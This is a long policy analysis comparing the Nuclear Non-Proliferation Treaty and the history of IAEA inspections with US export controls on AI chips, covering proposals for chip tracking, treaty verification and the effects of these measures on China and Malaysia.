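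China is one of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Its Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) praised the treaty's "enormous contribution" to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and advancing the security of all countries. China evidently doesn't think unequal rules for a dangerous technology are always wrong, which makes its general complaint about discrimination in chips less persuasive. It can still argue that the chip rules, unlike the nuclear ones, did not come with a treaty.

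### Why almost everyone joined

The main defence of the NPT is that it also protects states without nuclear weapons. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gets its neighbours to give them up too, with inspectors to check. For most governments this is worth more than equality with the United States, because the realistic alternative was that more countries would have nuclear weapons, not that the five nuclear-weapon states would disarm. Graham and Shaw (1998) link the decision to extend the treaty in 1995 to the belief that additional nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham led the American effort to win that extension, so he is not a neutral source, but the belief was widespread.

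In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American alliances gave Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty did give some governments a recognised way to disarm and prove it. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

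The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA's list of the 25 states that opposed it or abstained includes Brazil, Argentina, Algeria, Cuba, Tanzania and France. All 25 except India have since joined the treaty.

The treaty now has 191 parties by the UN's count, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. These four countries have about a fifth of the world's people, nearly all in India and Pakistan, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. Near-universal membership is therefore good evidence that most countries find the bargain tolerable, but it does little to show that the treaty restrains the countries most determined to have a bomb.

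Membership in the treaty is weaker evidence that countries think the bargain is fair. A small country that refused to join would not have got a better treaty, and would have found it harder to buy a reactor. Some governments, such as South Korea's, joined under American pressure. Members can withdraw on three months' notice, and only North Korea has tried. The others may stay because they are satisfied, or because they know that everyone would suspect a departing member of building a bomb. The developing countries' statements suggest a mixture: they want the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their promises and the remaining states to join, and they don't threaten to leave.

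### The treaty and the chip rules compared

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | US chip rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Each state chose to join and may leave | BIS writes the rules; a few governments have agreed to cooperate |
| Duties of the powerful | Not to spread the weapons; to negotiate on disarmament | None towards other countries |
| Promised benefits | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | No general promise; BIS decides on licences |
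| Inspector | The IAEA, an intergovernmental body | BIS, with data from companies such as Nvidia |
| Contesting a finding | A state can argue its case before the IAEA's board | A company can ask American officials to reconsider |
| Civilian uses | None for the weapons; many for the material | Most uses of the chips |

Malaysia consented much more fully to the NPT than to American chip controls. It ratified the treaty after a negotiation in which developing countries had taken part. When BIS issued its chip rule in November 2026, the Malaysian government had to ask the US government what the rule required. Malaysia did in a sense consent to American controls in its 2025 trade agreement, but it did so in exchange for lower tariffs, and the agreement doesn't yet bind it.

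The chip rules are more like nuclear supplier groups than like the treaty. By the Zangger Committee's own account, 15 states that were actual or potential nuclear suppliers met informally in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to agree on how to control their exports. Their customers had no vote, which is why developing countries still complain about such groups. But the committee was carrying out a duty in Article III that its customers had accepted, and its members had to agree with one another, while BIS is under neither constraint.

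The five nuclear powers have kept their disarmament promise badly, but other states can still cite it against them at the treaty's review conference every five years. The US government has made no comparable promise about chips. It hasn't agreed to limit its own computing power, report its own data centres to anyone abroad, or relax the controls once other countries meet a standard. A Malaysian diplomat who complains that the chip rules are unfair therefore can't cite a US commitment that Washington has broken.

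Article IV also gives states that pass their inspections a basis for claiming access to peaceful nuclear trade. Developing countries argue from it that members under full IAEA safeguards should face no further restrictions on that trade, though suppliers disagree. By contrast, a data centre in Johor that passes every American check gains no right to buy more chips.

The Non-Aligned Movement objects to much of how the five nuclear-weapon states have behaved, but it expresses "full confidence" in the IAEA's impartiality and professionalism. The agency answers to a board of 35 states, including many developing countries. Inspections under unequal rules can evidently still win trust when powerful states don't run them. The American officers who check chips, by contrast, report to the department that decides who may buy them, and some of their data comes from the company that sells them.

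A state that disputes an IAEA finding can put its case to the agency's board before the board votes. It can take some disagreements to arbitration, but not a board finding of non-compliance. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the American agencies that listed it decide, and American courts can review very little of what BIS does. The company's government has no dedicated forum for contesting the listing. China requested consultations at the World Trade Organization over the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the organisation to judge.

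The nuclear procedures also have limits, because a state's right to be heard at the IAEA is worth less if another party to the dispute resorts to force before the process ends. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month.

The nuclear comparison fits worst on civilian use. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs need around 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Inspectors could not draw a similar distinction by measuring an H100, because the same chip can train a targeting system or a fraud detector. The TPP limit is based on how much computing a customer has, regardless of its purpose. Chip controls therefore affect far more harmless activity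 for every dangerous project they stop than nuclear controls do, and countries denied chips lose part of an ordinary industry.

### Where the chip rules are easier to defend

The US extends its jurisdiction to chips abroad, but it doesn't require any country to renounce advanced AI. It hasn't asked Malaysia, for example, to promise never to have a frontier model. India would have to give up its nuclear weapons to join the NPT, but it can build its own AI chips, train any model it likes and still buy from Nvidia.

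Most countries can also still buy AI chips, and even Malaysian companies can apply for a licence, whereas the NPT bars 186 of its 191 members from having nuclear weapons at all. There is no lesser version of a nuclear weapon for those countries to have instead, while a country that must wait three months for chips will probably get most of what it wanted.

BIS can change its rules quickly. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which ranked countries, after four months, and a single new rule could take Malaysia off the high-risk list. By contrast, no one has ever amended the NPT, and its cut-off date has kept India in the same position since 1968.

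Being able to change the rules quickly favours the country that writes them, however. Companies had only days to prepare for the November rule, and a country that persuades one administration to treat it better may have to start again with the next. Brazil can only guess why it is on the chip list. The NPT's discrimination is at least predictable, since India knows exactly why it can't be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

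Washington could lessen its disadvantage without negotiating a treaty. Besides publishing its criteria for the list, it could give governments a hearing before adding them and promise licences within a fixed time to data centres with a clean record. These steps would give the chip rules a weak version of Article IV. The rules would still have no equivalent of Article VI, because the United States would accept no limit on itself.

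### Nuclear comparisons in the AI debate

People who want to control AI draw on different parts of the nuclear system. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international body would inspect projects above a certain level of capability, in principle including those of American companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That comparison supports denying chips to a rival but implies no duty for the seller.

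In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the most developed case for governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. They argue that China and the United States share this interest, which closely parallels the NPT's appeal to its members. But they expect the great powers to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Countries that can't make such threats would be subject to the tracking without getting a promise like the one in Article VI.

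In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as an approach to AI. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI spreads too easily for such a policy to last, and that trying to restrict it would concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Their objection is more convincing for models, which anyone can copy, than for chips, which come from very few factories. But the advantage of American-owned data centres in Malaysia shows that their worry about concentrated power does apply to chips.

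In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body considered an international AI agency, drawing on the IAEA among other examples, but decided not to recommend one yet. It also looked at seven leading international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. If the same few governments wrote an AI treaty and then invited everyone else to sign, they would repeat what Trivedi objected to in 1967, when the superpowers and their allies had discussed the draft nuclear treaty among themselves for about a year before showing it to him.

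## How US nuclear inspections passed to an international agency

Before the International Atomic Energy Agency had any inspectors, American officials checked the reactors and fuel that the United States had supplied abroad. The agency began taking over much of that work in 1963, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended inspections to nearly every country without nuclear weapons. This transfer is the closest historical case of one state's monitoring becoming international. But the United States handed over only the inspections, and it continued to decide who could buy its reactors and fuel.

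### American reactors and American inspectors

Congress changed the law in 1954 so that the government could share civilian nuclear technology, and Turkey signed the first agreement under it in May 1955. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped to negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981, so he knew the events well but was not a detached observer. He shows that rivalry with Moscow drove the programme. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union brought nuclear power to Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle". By 1968 the Soviet Union had 26 agreements, in which it asked for a promise of peaceful use and the return of the used fuel, but not for inspections.

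Most early American exports were small. Indonesia got a 250-kilowatt research reactor, about the size a university might have, and about 3 kg of enriched uranium. The agreements of 1955 covered only research reactors and uranium enriched to no more than 20%, and let American officials look at them from time to time. Power reactors would produce large amounts of plutonium, so from 1956 the United States wrote much stronger rights for itself into its agreements. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, describes these rights. American inspectors had access at any time to any place or data they needed to account for the material. The United States could also approve the design of a plant and require its operator to keep records. The same rights covered any plutonium made in a supplied reactor and whatever the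 country later made with that plutonium.

The inspections were fairly gentle. The American embassy usually had instructions to give the host country about three weeks' notice. Inspectors compared the country's records with American ones, counted fuel elements and checked serial numbers. They used a portable gamma-ray detector to confirm that an element held enriched uranium, and looked for the blue glow that used fuel gives off under water. Indonesia welcomed an American inspector in January 1965, a few months before the chairman of the hearings remarked on forecasts of a break in diplomatic relations.

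These rights covered only what the United States had supplied. Israel accepted inspections of a small American-supplied reactor near the coast, but the agreement gave American inspectors no right to enter its larger, French-supplied reactor in the Negev desert.

### Bhabha and the agency's statute

Twelve countries drafted the IAEA's statute in Washington in early 1956. The United States proposed inspection rights modelled on those in its own agreements, and India opposed them. India's chief spokesman was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its nuclear programme.

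Under the draft, a state would face inspections only if it received help through the agency or asked to be inspected. Bhabha objected that a country able to build its own reactors or bombs would never have to admit an inspector, while a poorer country that accepted help would never be free of them. This was because inspections would follow each new generation of nuclear material. Several developing countries likened this to colonialism. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history of the agency, adds that vagueness about how inspections would work encouraged these countries to believe the great powers were trying to limit their access to the technology.

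The argument was sharpest over plutonium, at a conference in New York that autumn. The draft let the agency require states to deposit with it any plutonium they didn't need for reactors they were running or building. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the agency's board, dominate the countries it helped. France and Switzerland worked out a compromise. According to an American account held by the National Security Archive, the agency lost the power to authorise each use of the plutonium, but the statute now explicitly required countries to deposit the surplus. The account's author thought the board would have adopted that policy anyway, so supporters of inspection gave up very little.

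Bhabha was right that the statute was unequal, but India also had its own reason to limit inspections. It tried to exclude natural uranium because it planned to use that fuel in the CIRUS reactor, which later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Bhabha was also willing to bargain. According to a confidential British record summarised in NonProArchive's *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), he accepted that safeguards on nuclear material had merit but questioned the need for them on equipment. The British representative told him that Britain would insist on both.

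Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed the most useful change to the statute, which allowed any state to ask the agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would request inspections of itself, and the drafters didn't bother to write a clause for recovering the cost. The agency later used Thailand's wording as a legal basis both for inspections under the NPT and for inspections inside the United States.

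### Three-party agreements

The IAEA opened in 1957 with, as Fischer put it, "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The following June, India proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division. The board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union on India's side.

The United States had meanwhile made the agency's position worse. In 1958 it agreed to supply Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European countries, and to let Euratom inspect its own members. The IAEA's first director general, an American, protested to President Eisenhower, and the American governor on the agency's board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Eisenhower cared more about binding West Germany into Western Europe. Fischer argues that the deal also removed the Soviet Union's reason to support IAEA inspections, since they would no longer cover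 West Germany, the country it distrusted most.

Japan gave the agency its first work. Canada had in effect donated the uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the board approved special inspection terms for it by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Negotiating separate terms for every reactor would have taken years, so the board began to write general rules. It published them as information circulars, or INFCIRCs:

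| Document | Final approval | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INFCIRC/26 | January 1961 | Reactors of less than 100 megawatts of heat |
| Its extension | February 1964 | Reactors of any size |
| INFCIRC/66 | September 1965 | A clearer version of the same rules |
| First revision | 1966 | Adds plants that extract plutonium from used fuel |
| Second revision | 1968 | Adds plants that make fuel |
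| INFCIRC/153 | 1971 | All peaceful nuclear material in an NPT member without nuclear weapons |

The Soviet Union switched to supporting inspections in June 1963. Its representative told a startled board that Moscow had always considered them the agency's most important task. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped, but Fischer thinks the main cause was Soviet worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

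Three months later the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first three-party transfer agreement. It took effect on 1 November, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963), and covered two large reactors and 11 smaller facilities. Under such agreements, the two governments asked the IAEA to carry out the checks in their existing contract, and American inspectors stopped doing so for as long as the agency did. By April 1965 the United States had concluded 12 of these agreements, and 20 partners, including India, had accepted IAEA inspections in principle.

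Japan had suggested the transfer in 1958. Fischer says every other partner at first objected strenuously, because they knew the American inspectors and didn't know who the agency might send. Israel feared that unfriendly officials would embarrass it by repeatedly proposing inspectors it would have to refuse. To address this, the agency consulted governments informally before it named anyone.

The Kennedy administration had debated how hard to push its partners, and generally preferred persuasion. But the partners still needed American fuel, and many of their agreements were about to expire. While Israel resisted IAEA inspections, Washington gave it only short extensions, the last for nine months in 1964. "We were trying to convince the country involved", the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Once Israel accepted the inspections,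 it got a ten-year extension. It also chose to keep buying its fuel directly from the United States, although it could have bought it through the agency.

The United States gave up real control over the inspection results. When a congressman asked whether it would get a complete report on the Israeli reactor, a State Department official replied, "That is not the intention." The agency could share details only with staff who needed them and, as far as necessary, with its board, where the United States held one of many seats. Members had worried about commercial espionage. But if inspectors found a violation, the board had to report it to every member and to the UN Security Council.

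By June 1970 the agency had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. Some of these came from transfers by other suppliers or from the agency's own projects. The safeguards budget had risen from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million.

### Tarapur

The hardest transfer involved the Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai, because India objected to the principle of inspections. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply India with two reactors and the enriched uranium to fuel them. India accepted inspections but had its reasoning written into the agreement, which was that the station would run only on American fuel, so checks on the equipment followed from checks on the fuel. Bhabha had long distinguished between fuel and equipment in this way, and the distinction let him accept inspection of the whole station without conceding that a supplier could demand it just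 for selling a reactor.

On 27 January 1971 India, the United States and the IAEA signed the agreement that moved inspections of Tarapur to the agency. It did not cover India's other reactors. Two IAEA inspectors were in India when it tested its nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, recounts that one of them did not understand why people at his hotel were smirking until he saw the newspapers. The inspectors had not missed anything they were entitled to see, because the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. Canada had supplied that reactor and the United States its heavy water in return for promises of peaceful use, without requiring international inspections.

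In 1978 Congress made American nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient country's nuclear activities. India refused, and France took over its fuel supply in the early 1980s. IAEA inspectors continued to visit, even after India's agreement with the United States expired in 1993. India would have had little reason to admit American inspectors once American fuel shipments stopped, so Washington might have lost these inspections if it had not transferred them to the IAEA.

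### Opening plants in the United States

The United States also tried to answer the complaint that it was never inspected itself. In 1962 it invited the IAEA to inspect three research reactors and a power reactor, partly to give inspectors practice. These were small, so its offer to open the Yankee power station in Rowe, Massachusetts, was more significant. Time's *Rowe's Reactor* reported that the United States announced the offer at disarmament talks in Geneva, and that the plant had cost $57 million and produced more than a billion kilowatt-hours a year. Yankee could make more than 100 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about a dozen bombs if each needs 8 kg, as the IAEA now assumes.

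The agency's board accepted the invitation on 11 June 1964, according to the IAEA agreement. By May 1965, inspectors had made 23 visits to five American reactors, including three to Yankee. Two of the Yankee visits were unannounced, and a lone Argentinian inspector made one of those. No other country had yet opened a plant to inspectors in this way, and a congressman complained that he liked "a little quid pro quo".

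The agency gained experience it could not easily have got elsewhere. In August and September 1967, ten inspectors stayed at West Valley, a plant in New York State, while it processed ten tons of used fuel from Yankee. They could account for all but 0.3% of the nuclear material. That was a good result for a small batch, but at a large plant separating 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs.

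Even this inspection was restricted, because the agreement covered the plutonium in Yankee's fuel but the uranium only as far as inspectors needed to check the plutonium. Sharpe (1968), a member of the agency's staff, called the limit "unnatural and artificial" in *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y*.

President Johnson went much further on 2 December 1967, during the NPT negotiations. He said that once inspections applied under the treaty, the United States would accept them for all its nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". West Germany and Japan had feared that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and take trade secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and France, the Soviet Union and China eventually accepted some inspections too.

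The offer imposed few constraints on the United States. The agreement didn't take effect until December 1980, and it let the United States withdraw a plant that became important to national security, or move nuclear material elsewhere. The IAEA could choose among more than 200 plants but picked only a handful at a time, because inspecting civilian fuel in a country that could legally make bombs was a poor use of its inspectors. The United States accepted some of the burden of inspection, but not the same obligations as West Germany. This reassurance probably helped win over the Germans and Japanese, but both governments also held out for special terms.

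### From single plants to whole countries

The transfers replaced US inspectors with agency inspectors, who had the same access. Under INFCIRC/66 the agency checked particular reactors and shipments of fuel, and a country could run other nuclear facilities without inspection. The NPT's country-wide checks needed a new kind of agreement.

The board opened the drafting to every member of the agency, and 48 took part. Between June 1970 and March 1971 they wrote the 116 paragraphs of INFCIRC/153. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted strict inspections, while the industrial countries that would be inspected wanted predictable ones and got much of what they asked for. Routine inspections would follow nuclear material through agreed points in a plant instead of giving inspectors access to the whole building. Each country would keep its own accounts, which the agency could check with independent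 measurements. If routine inspections were not enough, the agency could seek a special inspection.

The inspected countries therefore accepted much wider coverage in exchange for less intrusion at each plant, and they helped write the terms. The bargain had a serious weakness, because routine inspections covered only sites that governments had declared. The agency strengthened its methods after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme. A few countries never accepted the wider system, and at the end of 1995 the older rules still applied to individual plants in India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba.

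Among countries willing to join the treaty, Euratom's members were the biggest obstacle. They wanted Euratom's own inspectors to do the work, with the IAEA making spot checks on Euratom. The IAEA refused, and the two sides signed a compromise in April 1973. Both organisations inspect, but Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's. Japan demanded nearly the same treatment and got it on condition that its national system became as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators said they had made these arrangements for technical reasons, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction". The real reason was that West Germany and Japan wouldn't have ratified the NPT otherwise. Both agreements took effect in 1977, so it took nearly two decades for IAEA inspectors to get into most of Western Europe.

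### The supplier clubs

Other controls on dangerous technology grew from American policy, but supplier countries continued to run them. The oldest was CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. It eventually had 17 members, and any of them could block another's request for an exception, which gave Washington a veto over its allies' sales. It had no international inspectors, and the countries it targeted could not join.

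CoCom closed in March 1994, after the end of the Cold War had removed its purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with Russia among its founders, and now has 42 members, though China has still not joined. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but each decides on its own export licences. Wassenaar has a wider membership than CoCom had, largely because it requires less of its members.

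India's 1974 nuclear test led to the third club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published their export rules in 1978. In 1992 the group made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of major sales, and it relied on the IAEA to check buyers. The group now has 48 members, including China, and decides by consensus. It has never become universal, even though the IAEA was already there to carry out inspections. Its members leave inspection to the IAEA but still decide who may buy, as Washington did with its own reactors in the 1960s.

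### What separates the cases

Four conditions accompanied the transfer of American inspections, and the clubs lacked most of them:

| | Body able to inspect | What suppliers gave up | Benefit to the countries controlled | Inspection of suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear agreements | IAEA | Inspections and most of the results | Reactors and fuel | A few civilian plants |
| CoCom | None | Nothing to its targets | None | None |
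| Wassenaar Arrangement | None | Nothing to outsiders | None promised | None |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | IAEA, for buyers | Nothing to outsiders | Possible trade, but no right to it | Only under separate agreements |

The evidence is strongest that the transfer depended on having an agency ready to take over inspections. US agreements had allowed for a transfer since 1956, but the United States couldn't use that option until the IAEA had rules and inspectors. The agency was useful to the United States even while it was weak, because inspecting small reactors let it build up its staff before large ones arrived.

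Passing inspections to an international agency also seems to require a supplier willing to give up its own. In the 1950s many members of Congress preferred American inspections because they distrusted the agency's Soviet-bloc members. Officials later decided that one country's inspectors could not cover a world with several suppliers, and that buyers would look for the supplier with the weakest checks, so Washington gave up its own inspections to get common ones.

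Countries that disliked the change still accepted it because of the benefits they would receive. Israel wanted fuel and India wanted a power station. But a supplier can use a benefit that a country can't get elsewhere to put pressure on it, so these cases can't show whether governments would have agreed without that pressure.

Of the possible conditions for transferring inspections to an international agency, there is the least evidence that the supplier must accept inspection itself. Japan asked for IAEA inspections four years before the agency visited any American reactor. American offers to accept inspection mattered more later, when the United States wanted rich countries to open their entire nuclear industries to inspectors, but even then Euratom's privileges may have mattered as much.

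This account rests on one successful transfer. The same supplier made all 12 agreements of 1963–65 with the same agency and much the same leverage, so they are not independent tests. The clubs are also imperfect comparisons, since CoCom existed to weaken an enemy and would probably have stayed closed even with inspectors. The four conditions leave out the Soviet Union's decision in 1963 to support the agency's inspections, without which the agency might have remained a Western service for Western customers. The Soviet Union made that decision largely for its own reasons, and the United States had delayed it by exempting Euratom from the agency's inspections in 1958.

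## Whether monitoring by one state prepares or spoils universal verification

The IAEA could take over American nuclear inspections because it already had rules and inspectors. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI chips. American monitoring might supply the first parts of one, such as working location checks and people who know how to inspect a data centre. At the same time, it might persuade China and others that checking chips is a way of holding them back, and push them towards chips that the checks don't cover.

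### What export enforcement can teach

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) make the clearest case that monitoring by one state prepares for universal verification. They describe ten ways to check exported chips and their buyers that the United States could introduce in about a year, and argue that using them on exports would test tools a later AI agreement might need. The checks would be worth introducing even if no agreement followed, because BIS would catch more smugglers.

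In the Super Micro case, for example, prosecutors allege that when inspectors came to look for servers the defendants had already shipped to China, the defendants put out dummies with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials and make sure the equipment works. The best test is to switch a chip on and have it sign a message with its secret key, which a dummy can't do. Treaty inspectors would have to guard against the same kind of deception.

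Export enforcement could also show how often the checks go wrong. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips fail at the same rate, about 90,000 a year, or 250 a day, will drop out of the records for innocent reasons. A location check that wrongly flagged one chip in 10,000 each day would add 2,000 false alarms a day. BIS can resolve a false alarm by telephoning a data centre in Johor, but between the United States and China each one could lead to an accusation of cheating. Apparently nobody has published a false-alarm rate for a large fleet, and export enforcement is a fairly safe setting in which to measure it.

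Researchers have had to rely on models instead. Tavenner reports that a team at CSET judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their effectiveness ratings are judgements, not test results.

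### From smugglers to governments

Monitoring that works against smugglers may not work under a treaty. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide from the Malaysian police as well as from BIS. Under a treaty, the cheat might be the government that employs the police, runs the customs records and controls the network that carries the location signals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review methods meant to work against such a government, and consider most of them years from being ready.

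Verifying a treaty would also take more than location checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. Knowing where a chip is helps with the second task but not much with the first.

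They propose six layers of evidence, each of which might be enough by itself if states developed it fully:

- security features inside the chips, which would record what the chips do;
- devices that copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signs of activity, also for comparison;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
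- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The three verification layers that depend on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight fairly detailed treaty proposals from several groups. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and seven include on-site inspectors, so most of what BIS is trying to build would be useful under a treaty. Only three include the export controls on AI chips that now accompany US monitoring.

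Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point in all of these schemes. Researchers have used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but have found the buildings that house them for only 15%. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look much like other buildings. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could train one model across 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, all too small for satellites to spot reliably.

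Export monitoring helps most with the problem of hidden chips. A chip that inspectors have tracked since it left the factory is much harder to hide later, and each year of unrecorded sales adds to the number that someone will have to find. This is a good argument for keeping records now, but it applies as much to chips sold in the United States as to chips sold abroad.

### The advice to tighten controls first

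Scher and Thiergart want governments to start early because the equipment takes a long time to put in place. They estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for designing more secure chips and waiting for them to replace enough of the old ones.

They also suggest that the United States could expand its export controls and by default refuse licenses for every country that isn't a close ally, though they doubt this is politically feasible. The chips would then be in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to agree to inspections. They admit that this could reduce American influence and speed up China's chip production, but don't know by how much.

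Inspecting 20 countries is easier than inspecting 150, but cutting the other 130 off from chips looks like a bad trade. Those countries would still have to promise not to buy smuggled chips or make their own, and they would have less reason to promise anything to a government that had just cut them off. Any extra chips China made would also be the ones American records cover worst.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more promising proposal, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would grow out of the export controls. Countries that signed it and followed its security rules could buy large numbers of advanced chips. Like the reactor deals of the 1960s, it would offer something in return for inspection. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the Wassenaar Arrangement as its model and leaves licensing to national agencies.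 Little might change for a data-centre owner in Johor under that model, since BIS would still decide what American companies could sell.

Baker and colleagues point to another possible benefit, which is that the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if inspectors could confirm how exported chips are used. Monitoring would then replace some export restrictions instead of enforcing them. BIS has so far taken only a partial step in this direction, by considering H200 sales to China in exchange for customer checks.

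### How monitoring could put countries off

China first encountered chip tracking as a proposal from members of Congress who wanted to keep chips out of China, and its internet regulator treated tracking as a security threat during the H20 affair. A Chinese official who later proposed letting foreign monitoring devices into Chinese data centres would have to explain why a technology that Beijing had denounced was now acceptable. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, which won't make that explanation easier, though Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of such tools.

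The order in which countries adopt monitoring also matters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a path on which governments first require secure monitoring hardware in approved data centres in "tier 2" countries, the middle tier of the abandoned US Diffusion Rule, and later use it for agreements among the major powers. The tier 2 countries would therefore try out the equipment before the United States accepted it under an agreement. They could easily conclude that the hardware was for countries Washington didn't trust.

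Transformer reported in 2025 the argument that compulsory tracking could also send foreign customers to Huawei, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. The Gulf companies and Malaysia have so far accepted American conditions, which is reassuring for Washington. But they had almost no alternative suppliers, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if Huawei could offer them a comparable chip.

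Strict enforcement also discourages honest declarations. A treaty would probably begin with each country declaring the chips it has. *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Chinese companies that declared those chips would be giving evidence to American prosecutors. Negotiators would need to offer some kind of amnesty, and each new indictment in the meantime gives the chips' owners another reason not to declare them.

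### Why China is turning to its own chips

In late November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. The American rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million such chips into China, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United* (Institute for Progress 2026), so Beijing was turning away a large part of what Washington was prepared to sell.

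Chinese factories can't fill the gap yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips together have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong was worth about two-thirds of everything Huawei would produce all year. (Cambricon and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but these figures cover only Huawei.)

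Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or that smugglers supplied in 2025. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects each Huawei chip to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

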